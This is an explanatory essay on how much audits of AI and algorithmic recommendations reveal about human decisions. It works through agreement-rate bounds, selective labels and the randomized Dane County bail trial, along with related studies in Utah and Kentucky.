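# Whether auditing AI recommendations reveals how human decision-makers use them

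## What an audit of recommendations measures and what it leaves out

Courts, child-protection agencies, employment offices and funding bodies often use software to help them make decisions about people. The software takes in information about a case and returns a score, a label or a proposed action. An official considers this output, perhaps along with a file or an interview, and decides. The software may be a simple statistical formula or a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.

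Researchers, journalists and regulators audit the recommendations that AI software gives officials for errors and bias. Most of them examine the software's output, but its effect on the public depends on what officials do with it. Each case leads to a recommendation, then a decision, then an outcome, and it is unclear how much studying the recommendation alone can reveal about the later steps.

Suppose a town council runs a hardship fund that lends residents up to £500. Software reads each application and shows the loan officer a recommendation, either "lend" or "refuse". A recommendation is a score, label or proposed action that software gives to the person who makes the final decision. The officer then lends or refuses, and a year later the borrower has repaid or has not. A decision that goes against the recommendation is an override. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the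 decision matches the recommendation, whatever the reason. Influence is the difference between the decision the officer made with the recommendation and the decision she would have made without it. An officer who reads the file, decides to refuse and only then sees "refuse" on the screen raises the agreement rate, though the software had no influence on her decision.

Nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because he never received the loan. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The council's repayment records cover only applicants an officer approved, so it is hard to count the software's mistakes or the officer's.

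An output audit examines the recommendations alone, for error rates, differences between groups or consistency, without data on the decisions that followed. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a similar approach as the narrow conception of an AI audit, in which the auditor feeds a system different inputs and assesses the outputs.

### What output auditors report

Much of this work compares rates between groups. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes such "group parity metrics" as the usual starting point for auditors. For the hardship fund, an auditor might ask what share of the people who would have repaid were labelled "refuse", and whether that share differs between ethnic groups. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared its true and false positive rates by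 race and found disparities. Other auditors check calibration, meaning whether the same score corresponds to the same real level of risk or need in each group. Zaccour and colleagues write that parity metrics make it possible to estimate the real-world impact of a model's decisions. This is true when the model makes the decision, but a judge who sees a COMPAS score can still decide otherwise, and the scores' error rates don't measure what judges did with them.

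With language models, auditors more often change one detail of the input and check whether the answer changes. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers sent employers identical résumés under different names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a difference between groups after they corrected for the number of tests. List order had about as large an effect as any demographic difference they measured, and candidates at the top gained a tenth of a rank. They conclude that "An audit certifies the interface and wording it tests". An official may well use the model through a different interface.

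An audit can also find no differences between groups even when recommendations vary widely between model configurations. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked 17 models in 24 configurations to assess patients in pain, changing only race, sex or name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction, although the test was less precise for opioid decisions than for pain ratings. Yet the share of responses that gave the same white male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. A hospital could learn little from the fairness result alone about the advice its doctors would get, and even less about what they would prescribe.

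### From model outputs to claims about people

Auditors usually go on from a model's outputs to make claims about how people use them, understandably, because the outputs matter through what people do with them. A recent audit of language models' opinions about the workplace shows how auditors typically make this step.

*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models pairs of mirrored statements, such as "Male managers tend to be more effective than female managers" and the same sentence with the sexes swapped. It scored each answer from −2 to +2 by how strongly the model agreed or disagreed. The test covered six topics in twelve languages and repeated each version thirty times, for a total of 43,200 responses. All ten models favoured female managers, by 0.18 to 0.51 points, mainly because they rejected the claim that men were more effective more firmly than they endorsed the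 claim that women were.

Guey and colleagues acknowledge that these scores capture reactions to general statements and do not show what a model would do when a company uses it to hire. They argue that the preference they measured still "propagates into human decisions", because personnel staff consult such models and people given biased recommendations mirror them, choosing the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Their own study had no human participants, and they write in their limitations that the relationship between their scores and harm in deployment requires further study.

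The 90% comes from an experiment by another team. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI models, whose racial preferences the researchers had set. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, but when the AI moderately preferred either group, their choices shifted toward that group. This is good evidence that recommendations can shift decisions. But the candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate. Applying the figure to BiasLab also means assuming that a general opinion about managers affects a recruiter the way a recommendation about a particular résumé does, and that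 sex and age work as race did. Those assumptions may be correct, but the answers of ten models are not enough to establish that.

The same inference appears in research on public services. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 care records from a London local authority, made a male and a female version of each, and had four language models summarise them. Meta's Llama 3 treated the versions alike, but Google's Gemma wrote in one case that the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and that the woman had "subsequent health complications". Care managers act on such notes, so Rickman infers that women might receive less care, and considers it optimistic to expect an in-person assessment to cancel the effect entirely. LSE's announcement, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), warns that language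 models "may be introducing gender bias into care decisions". The concern is reasonable and suitably hedged, but the data contain no care decisions. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious and leaves it to a future experiment to test how a model changes a human résumé reviewer's bias.

### How far two equal rates can disagree

Matching refusal rates would not show that the hardship fund's officers follow the software's recommendations. The auditor can learn from the software's outputs that it recommends refusing 30 of every 100 applications. Even if she also learns from another source that the officers refuse 30 of every 100, they may be refusing different applications from the ones the software recommends refusing.

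If the loan officers refused the same 30 of 100 applicants that the software recommended refusing, agreement is 100%. If they refused 30 different people, then 30 applicants were denied a loan although the software recommended lending, another 30 got one although it recommended refusal, and the officers and software agree only on the remaining 40. Equal refusal rates of 30% are therefore compatible with agreement anywhere from 40% to 100%.

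For the general case, let *a* be the share of cases in which the software recommends refusal, *d* the share in which officials refuse, and *x* the share in which both happen. Agreement consists of the cases where both refuse, *x*, and those where neither does, 1 − *a* − *d* + *x*. Together these make 1 − *a* − *d* + 2*x*. The overlap *x* cannot exceed the smaller of *a* and *d*. It cannot fall below zero either, nor below *a* + *d* − 1, because two shares that add up to more than the whole must overlap. Inserting the extreme values gives the limits:

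|1 − *a* − *d*| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |*a* − *d*|

The table below gives these values for a few invented pairs of rates. The "no connection" column shows *ad* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*), the agreement expected if the decisions were statistically independent of the recommendations.

| Software recommends refusal | Officials refuse | Lowest agreement | No connection | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
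| 30% | 30% | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 90.5% | 100% |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 46% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 50% | 62% | 90% |

When refusals are rare, a high agreement rate is almost automatic. In the row with 5%, for example, an agency could truthfully report 90% agreement between its staff and its software even if the two had never refused the same person.

All this assumes that the auditor knows the decision rate, *d*. An output audit supplies only *a*, which places no limit on how often decisions agree with recommendations. For any value of *a*, some decision rate is compatible with complete agreement and another with no agreement at all.

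### When a gap between groups vanishes or doubles

Fairness audits mostly concern differences between groups, and these can change just as freely between the recommendation and the decision. Suppose that 100 people from the east of the town and 100 from the west apply to the fund. The software recommends refusing 30 of the easterners and 40 of the westerners, and the auditor reports a gap of ten percentage points. Suppose also that officers always accept a recommendation to lend, and that only their response to a recommendation to refuse varies.

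| How officers treat recommendations to refuse | East refused | West refused | Gap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow all of them | 30 | 40 | 10 points | 100% |
| Follow all for the east, three quarters for the west | 30 | 30 | none | 95% |
| Follow two thirds for the east, all for the west | 20 | 40 | 20 points | 95% |

In the second row, the officers have removed the software's gap, perhaps because they have information about the west side that the software lacks. In the third row, they have doubled it. If they did so because they already thought of westerners as bad payers, this is selective adherence, which means following recommendations more readily when they fit a stereotype or prior belief about the group concerned. In both rows, officers refuse 60 of the 200 applicants and agree with the software in 190 cases. An auditor with only the complete output audit, the overall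 refusal rate and the overall agreement rate could not tell the fair office from the unfair one.

A clean audit would not rule out unequal decisions either. If the software recommended refusing 30 people on each side of town and officers followed its recommendations as in the third row, they would refuse 20 easterners and 30 westerners.

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) describes another way an audit of recommendations can mislead, even if officials do not accept advice for one group and reject it for another. In the paper's model, a decision-maker starts with a belief about each group's average and revises it after seeing a prediction. Suppose she believes that women score ten points below men on a test, when past data show a gap of two points, and she is equally unsure about both groups. A prediction that ignores sex moves her estimates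 for women and men by the same amount, so the ten-point gap remains. Separate predictions for women and men move her estimates towards the data, and with enough data the gap shrinks to two points. An auditor who checked the predictions for equal treatment would approve the one that ignores sex and object to the separate predictions, which reduce the disparity.

In a laboratory experiment, Gillis and colleagues also asked participants to estimate people's mathematics scores from age, gender, education and the average result of similar test-takers. When that average pooled men and women, participants rated women lower overall, although the women had done better. When it was specific to gender, the difference was indistinguishable from zero, so the pooled average, which looks fairer, led to less fair estimates. The researchers call the results preliminary and attribute them to participants misjudging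 how education relates to performance for each gender, a subtler error than the prejudice in their model.

### Matching, changing and following the right ones

People who say officials "follow the algorithm" may mean that decisions match recommendations, that recommendations changed decisions, or that officials accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Evidence for any one of these is poor evidence for the other two.

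The easiest thing to establish is how often decisions match recommendations. Calculating this agreement rate requires a list of recommendations and a list of decisions for the same cases.

It is harder to tell whether the recommendations changed any decisions, because every case has two possible decisions, one with the recommendation and one without, and the records contain only one of them. An officer who agrees with the software in 90 of 100 cases might have agreed in 85 without seeing it, so the software may have changed as few as five decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a laboratory study in which algorithmic advice led participants to change their predictions in 7% of cases. Counting matches would also have included all the cases in which participants already agreed with the algorithm. Comparing refusal rates before and after officers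 start using the software can instead understate its effect. If the software leads officers to refuse ten loans they would have approved and approve ten they would have refused, the refusal rate stays the same even though twenty applicants receive a different decision.

The cleanest remedy is to randomise the cases in which the decision-maker sees a recommendation, as a trial did with a bail judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. Cases with and without a recommendation are then alike on average, so a systematic difference between the decisions comes from the recommendation.

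The agreement rate doesn't show whether people follow the right recommendations, because it doesn't depend on which ones they override. Suppose the software is right in 90 of 100 applications, and that we can know this despite selective labels. If the officer overrides it ten times, the agreement rate is 90%, but all 100 decisions are right if she overrides the ten errors and only 80 are if she overrides ten correct recommendations.

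Automation bias is following a machine's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. The loan officer makes an error of commission when she refuses an applicant whose payslips, in the file, contradict the software. She makes an error of omission when she fails to check a forged document because no warning appeared. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's recommendation even where following it would give better results. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a form in which people discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, although it still outperforms the human alternative. The same paper cites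 an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, so it is not safe to assume that the recommendations people override are the wrong ones.

An override is not necessarily a mistake, even when the software's prediction was correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a risk score usually covers only one of the considerations relevant to a decision, and that a worker may trust the score and still decide against it. A loan officer may accept that an applicant will probably not repay but lend anyway because the applicant is about to lose his home. Whether that was a good decision depends on the fund's purpose, so it cannot be judged from repayment data alone.

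### When the recommendations are enough

There is a case in which an output audit does describe the decisions. If officials always do what the software recommends, because of a rule or because nobody has time to read the files, each decision equals its recommendation, and the error rates and group gaps carry over unchanged. (The audit would still not reveal influence, since the officials might have decided the same way unaided.)

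A weaker condition is enough to infer gaps between groups. Suppose officials follow a share *f* of "refuse" recommendations and override a share *h* of "lend" recommendations by refusing. A group for which the software recommends refusal at rate *a* then has an actual refusal rate of *fa* + *h*(1 − *a*). If *f* and *h* are the same for two groups, the gap in decisions equals the gap in recommendations multiplied by *f* − *h*. With *f* at 90% and *h* at 10%, a ten-point gap in recommended refusals becomes an eight-point gap in actual refusals. If *f* and *h* differ by group but are known, the same formula gives each group's refusal rate. Claims about errors also require the rates at which officials follow right and wrong recommendations.

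So an audit of the recommendations is enough when the person always follows them, or follows them at a known and stable rate. The rate is known if somebody has already compared recommendations with decisions, or has good grounds for thinking that officials have no real choice. It is stable if it still holds when caseloads, staff or the software change.

The software may change even if no one at the agency changes it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. Of four models audited in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and another was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for graduates of elite universities had fallen by about a fifth. New York City, which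 requires bias audits of hiring software, accepts a result for up to a year. A follow rate measured on last year's model may also be out of date, because officials respond to the recommendations they receive, and those may have changed.

### Whether audits cover human use

Auditors could collect the missing data themselves, and some authors now treat this as a distinct task. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists human-AI interaction audits separately from checks on whether a system functions reliably, because people interpret and act on the system's outputs.

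Audits that reach beyond an AI model to its connections with other components, users and surroundings appear scarce, though the available counts are rough. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched for such audits and kept 58 of 4,259 documents. These figures don't give the share of all audits that reach beyond the model, because the 4,259 included 1,443 duplicates and many irrelevant documents, and the searches date from November 2024. Of the 58, 48.3% dealt with interaction with users and 51.7% with the setting in which people use the system. Only four (6.9%) assessed oversight, meaning whether someone clearly holds and exercises the authority to decide. Nearly two thirds conceptualised or proposed an audit approach instead of applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues also cite an earlier count of measures for responsible AI, in which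 57.3% targeted the model and 3% the full system.

Limited access partly explains why audits measure recommendations and leave out the decisions people make with them. Zaccour and colleagues note that an audit of the wider setting requires broad access to the organisation as well as the system, which outside auditors rarely get. Anyone with an account can send a language model ten thousand invented résumés, but the human decisions are recorded in the agency's own case files.

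## A bail judge in Wisconsin who saw the recommendation only in randomly chosen cases

Dane County, Wisconsin, gave researchers at Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab its bail software's recommendations and its court's decisions in the same cases. The county also agreed to show the judge the recommendation in only about half of the cases, chosen at random. The researchers could therefore measure how much the recommendations influenced the judge's decisions, as well as how often the judge agreed with them.

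### The hearing and the scores

People whom the police arrest and keep in jail go before a court commissioner, normally within 48 hours. The commissioner acts as the judge at this hearing, and most studies of the randomized trial use the word "judge". The judge can impose cash bail, which the person must deposit with the court to go free, or accept a signature bond, a promise to return for trial that requires no payment. This choice doesn't fully determine who goes home. Some people pay their bail and leave, while others have a signature bond but stay in jail because another authority, such as the immigration service, has asked the jail to hold them.

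The software is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points formula funded by the foundation Arnold Ventures and used in dozens of American jurisdictions. As Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, the PSA uses a person's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or sex. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags some people as an elevated risk for violent crime. A second formula, which each jurisdiction adapts to its own laws and policies, turns the scores into a recommendation.

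*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule for Dane County. The software recommends a signature bond if both scores are 4 or lower and there is no flag. It recommends a large cash bond if either score is 6 or there is a flag. In the remaining cases, where the higher score is 5, it recommends a small cash bond. Most analyses of the trial combine small and large cash bonds. The judge can ignore the recommendation, and also has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and what the lawyers say at the hearing.

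Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing for a man who had missed a court date and was accused by prosecutors of throwing a woman to the floor and punching her. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail and the defence for a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call", ordered a signature bond and said this was to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". We can't tell from this remark what the commissioner would have done without the assessment.

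### Why the case number decided

A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. Only the clerk knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not time a charge to obtain or avoid a printout. This design is called randomised provision. Because staff also calculated the PSA for odd-numbered cases, the researchers could compare the judge's decisions in those cases with recommendations the judge had not seen.

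Comparing decisions before and after the county introduced the PSA would have been much less informative. Dane County had shortened the wait for a first hearing ten months earlier, and it made text-message reminders of court dates more widely available around the same time. Either change could have affected who came back to court. With random assignment, both groups experience such changes equally. In the *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues list four before-and-after studies from elsewhere of the PSA or of reforms that included it, with conflicting results: two found more releases without bail and no change in missed court dates, one found fewer missed court dates, and one found more.

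The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The most detailed analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,891 cases from the first 12 of those 30 months. It includes only each person's first arrest, to reduce the chance that an earlier case would affect the judge's decision in a later one.

### Most of the agreement was there already

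An auditor who had only the recommendations would have learned that the software recommended cash bail in 679 of the 1,891 cases (36%). The judge imposed cash bail in 25% of cases without the printout and 26% with it. The counts come from an earlier version of the same paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
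|---|---|---|
| Software and judge both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Software chose cash bail, judge a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Software chose a signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Software and judge both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge's decisions matched the software's recommendations in 70% of the cases in which the judge did not see the printout. About 57% would have matched even if the decisions had been unrelated to the recommendations, and much of the remaining agreement is probably due to the judge and the formula using the same criminal records. Providing the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect plausibly lies between about 2 and 10 points. If the county had provided the printout in every case, its records would have shown about 75% agreement, which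 could easily have been misread as the judge following the software three times out of four.

A comparison of bail rates would not have shown this effect, because 705 people in each group happened to receive a signature bond. The printout appears to have moved some decisions toward cash bail and others toward signature bonds. When the software recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the software recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it.

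These last figures can also be used to estimate how much of a disparity in the recommendations would carry over into decisions. If the judge followed 52% of recommendations for cash bail and overrode 11% of those for a signature bond in every group, a ten-point gap between two groups in recommended bail would become a gap of about four points in actual bail. But the rates probably differed between groups. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that agreement rose especially for white and male arrestees. Imai and colleagues report suggestive evidence that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. Only 400 of the arrestees were women, so this could easily be due to chance.

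### What the 5.6 points leave open

The rise in agreement equals the share of cases in which the printout moved the judge towards the recommendation, minus the share in which it moved the judge away. A rise of 5.6 percentage points could mean that the printout changed 5.6% of decisions, all towards the recommendation, or that it changed 25.6%, with 15.6% moving towards the recommendation and 10% away.

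A judge could have good reasons to move away from the recommendation after seeing it. For example, she might see on the printout that a high score comes from court dates missed many years ago, and release someone on whom she would otherwise have imposed bail. Given the counts in the table, the printout could have changed anywhere from about 5% to about 51% of decisions. The upper end is hard to believe, since the judge would have had to reverse nearly every decision in which the software recommended cash bail, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how judges behave.

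*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) provides a way to state such assumptions. In the paper, *D*(*r*) is the decision a person would make on receiving recommendation *r*. In the bail setting, *r* can be 0 for a signature bond, 1 for cash bail or ∅ for no recommendation. Every case therefore has three "potential decisions", only one of which happens. Each potential decision is either a signature bond or cash bail, so there are eight possible patterns, which McLaughlin and Spiess sort into four types of response.

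| Type of response | If the software recommends a signature bond, *D*(0) | If there is no recommendation, *D*(∅) | If the software recommends cash bail, *D*(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | signature | signature | signature |
| Ignore | cash | cash | cash |
| Comply | signature | signature | cash |
| Comply | signature | cash | cash |
| Defy | cash | signature | signature |
| Defy | cash | cash | signature |
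| Change | cash | signature | cash |
| Change | signature | cash | signature |

The paper's monotonicity assumption is that *D*(0) ≤ *D*(∅) ≤ *D*(1), meaning that a recommendation can only move the person towards the recommended action or have no effect. This rules out the "defy" and "change" rows. Two facts then describe any case completely: what the person would decide without a recommendation and whether she would comply with one.

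Under this assumption, the Dane County counts imply that the printout caused about 30 people in every thousand cases to receive cash bail and about 22 to avoid it, which is why the total hardly changed. Without the printout, the judge would have disagreed with the software in 30% of cases, and the printout turned nearly a fifth of those disagreements into agreement. That fraction is perhaps the best single measure of how much the judge deferred to the software, and it is far lower than the 75% agreement rate suggests.

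The trial still can't show how willing the judge was to comply in general. Suppose the judge sees a recommendation for a signature bond and orders one, but would have done so anyway. The judge might have ignored the recommendation, or might have been ready to obey any recommendation. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the judge would have done if the software had recommended cash bail for the same person, and the trial did not vary the recommendation itself.

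McLaughlin and Spiess also point out that a person's response to a recommendation can depend on the whole rule that produces the recommendations. If the software recommended cash bail for nearly everyone, a judge would probably take each such recommendation less seriously. The one-fifth figure from Dane County therefore applies only to the current formula, and might change if the county revised it.

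### Counting mistakes that nobody can observe

Selective labels make it harder to establish whether the printout improved decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a signature bond as a mistake if the person then commits a new crime, measured in practice by whether police arrest or cite them for one. They count cash bail as a mistake if the person would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. The records show only the first kind of mistake, just as the hardship fund's records cover only applicants who received a loan. The judge may also have reacted to something the researchers can't see, such as a lawyer's remark, so they can't safely assume that people given cash bail would have behaved like similar people given signature bonds.

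It is therefore impossible to calculate the judge's error rate, with or without the printout. But Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomisation makes it possible to calculate the difference between the two rates. Because cases were assigned at random, the groups with and without the printout contain, on average, the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Some of these people received a signature bond, and they can be counted from the records. The others received cash bail, which was an error. The two shares add up to the same total in both groups, so if the first is one percentage point higher in one group, the second must be one point lower in that group.

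The counts of new crimes in Imai and colleagues, which differ slightly from those in the later papers, can illustrate the calculation.

| Share of all cases in the group | No printout | Printout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (mistake) | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new crime (correct) | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 points |
| Cash bail, would have committed no new crime on a signature bond (mistake) | unknown | unknown | −0.7 points |

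The judge's total error rate, counting both kinds of mistake, was 1.7 points lower with the printout. The standard error is about 3.6 points, so the result is compatible with a substantial improvement, no change or a moderate worsening. With their updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no statistically significant difference, either overall or for any group by race or sex. They also found no significant evidence that the judge chose the right recommendations to override.

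The paper calls these estimates "relatively precise", which seems generous. According to the power calculation in the supplement by Ben-Michael and colleagues, a trial with 2,000 cases has only about a 30% chance of detecting a five-point difference in error rates. If the judge never moved away from a recommendation, the printout changed only about 5% of decisions, so it could have lowered the error rate by at most about five points, and only if every change corrected a mistake. The interim analysis could easily have failed to detect even that improvement. The data are much better evidence that the printout had a modest influence on the judge's decisions than that this influence failed to improve them.

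### The software deciding alone

The software did not decide any case in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues can give only bounds on how much better or worse the county would do if it let the software decide. These bounds are the lowest and highest values that the data allow.

When the judge and the software choose the same action, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference between their error rates. In the group without the printout, they disagreed in 284 cases. In 195 of these, the software recommended cash bail and the judge accepted a signature bond, so the records show who was right. In the other 89, or 9.4% of the group, the judge imposed cash bail against the software's recommendation, and nobody knows how these people would have behaved on a signature bond. The judge was right every time if all of them would have committed new crimes, and wrong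 every time if none would have. Each case in which the judge was wrong rather than right adds a mistake to the judge's total and removes one from the software's, so the difference in error rates could lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide.

In the other half of the trial, the judge saw the printout and imposed cash bail against the recommendation in only 7.4% of cases, so more of the people whom the software would have released had outcomes on record. Because these people are alike on average in the two groups, the researchers can use what they learn in one group to limit the possibilities in the other. This narrows the range to a width of 15 points or less.

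Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the software alone would impose unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. They found no significant overall difference in how often a signature bond led to a new crime. They conclude in their abstract that replacing the judge with the software gives worse decisions, but overall the data clearly favour the judge only if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a signature bond followed by a new crime. With equal weights the comparison is inconclusive, though the software is not clearly better at any weight they tried.

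According to the supplement, the same method shows that a blanket policy of signature bonds, with no cash bail at all, beats the judge once an unnecessary cash bail counts roughly twice as much as the other mistake. The judge therefore clearly beats the software without clearly losing to that policy only when the weight on unnecessary cash bail is between 1.78 and about 2. The software seems to do poorly largely because it is harsher than the judge. It recommends cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%.

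The 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues reports that following the software's recommendations would also have led to unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white than for white arrestees, but the researchers found no such disparity in the judge's decisions. An auditor who detected this bias in the recommendations and assumed that the bail decisions shared it would probably have been wrong, although a sample of this size could hide a smaller disparity.

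The researchers also tested a language model, Meta's Llama 3. They told it that it was a judge in Dane County, gave it the facts that go into the PSA and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Like the PSA, Llama 3 would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, and its rate was higher in every group they examined. The test used one older model and one prompt, which left out the police account and the lawyers' arguments that the judge had, so it provides little evidence about how a current model with the full file would perform.

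### What the judge may have learned from other cases

The same judge decided cases with and without the printout, and the comparison assumes that seeing it in one case doesn't affect decisions in another. But a judge who repeatedly sees that several missed court dates produce a high score may start to treat such records more strictly even when there is no printout. The two sets of decisions would then become more alike, and the trial would understate the software's influence. According to Greiner and colleagues, the county had begun giving the PSA to judicial officers about a month before the trial started, so there had already been some opportunity to learn.

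Limiting the analysis to first arrests rules out the judge remembering a particular person's earlier scores, but the judge could still learn how the formula works and apply it in cases without a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite evidence from their earlier work that is consistent with no such spillover between cases. McLaughlin and Spiess use separate notation for decisions made without a recommendation by someone who otherwise works with the software and decisions made by someone who has no software at all. The trial measured the first kind, but a county that wants to know what would happen if it abolished the PSA needs evidence about the second.

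The error calculation also assumes that the printout affects a person's later behaviour only through the choice between cash bail and a signature bond. The commissioner in the Urban Milwaukee story mentioned the assessment in front of the defendant, who might have behaved differently after hearing about it. A larger concern is that the recommendation also covers how closely the county should supervise the person after release, which the two-by-two tables leave out. Neither problem affects the rise in agreement, since that calculation doesn't use later behaviour. But the judge's reading of the printout may not fully explain the rise, because the lawyers on both sides also received it and could have changed their arguments.

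*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which reuses the data, notes that all the cases in the original study went to a single judge. This limits what one can conclude about other decision-makers. To examine how the results might vary between judges, the paper had to simulate dividing the cases among imaginary judges.

### The final results, and the same scores in Utah

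In January 2024 the lab reported on the whole trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which confirms that the printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. The effect was larger for some people than the interim average. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, for whom the software recommends at least a small cash bond, 58% received a signature bond without the printout and 45% with it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for nearly all of the difference.

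These changes had no detectable effect on outcomes. New crimes followed in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it, and violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly. Danser and colleagues offer two explanations but call both uncertain. One is that the PSA predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court dates at surprisingly similar rates. An output audit could have shown this by comparing the scores with later behaviour. The other is that bail itself makes little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail, which examining the recommendations would not have revealed.

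The lack of an effect is unsurprising if both estimates are roughly right. If the printout changed about 5% of decisions, and about 5% of people respond to bail, it would have changed what an arrestee went on to do in about one case in 400, unless it happened to change decisions for those same people. Some of these changes would have been for the better and some for the worse, and a trial of this size could not detect so small an effect.

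The county ended the randomization without waiting for these findings. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. This left no comparison group, so the county's records from after that date can't be used to measure the software's influence.

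The lab ran a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges make the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests there. Utah uses the same scores as Wisconsin but has its own formula for turning them into recommendations. The software recommended release without bail in about 65% of cases, but judges granted it in 18% without the printout and 24% with it. Judges agreed with the software in about 42% of cases without the printout and 48% with it.

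The printout raised agreement with the recommendations by about six points in both places, though agreement started at very different levels. The software's recommendations in Dane County were harsher than the judge's decisions, and the bail rate stayed the same. In Utah, where the recommendations were much more lenient than the judges' decisions, the share of people released without bail rose by about five points. An auditor who assumed that judges follow the recommendations would have overestimated the use of cash bail in Wisconsin and greatly underestimated it in Utah.

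## Judges in Kentucky and Virginia before and after they were given recommendations

The printout in Dane County gave the judge risk scores and a recommended bail decision together, so the trial could not show which influenced the judge. Kentucky introduced them separately. Its judges could already hear each defendant's risk level before June 2011, when a new law added an explicit recommendation for some defendants but not others. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to estimate the effect of the recommendation separately from that of the underlying risk prediction.

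### A new default for nine in ten cases

Kentucky judges usually set bail by telephone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer called the judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer had also filled in the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case, for example, added seven points, and a previous felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer told the judge the risk level but not the number of points.

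The judge could require money for release or release the defendant without it. Albright calls the second option lenient bail. The choice can determine whether a defendant is jailed before trial. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

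From 8 June 2011, the law recommended lenient bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the points or the risk levels. Judges had to give a reason to override the recommendation, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

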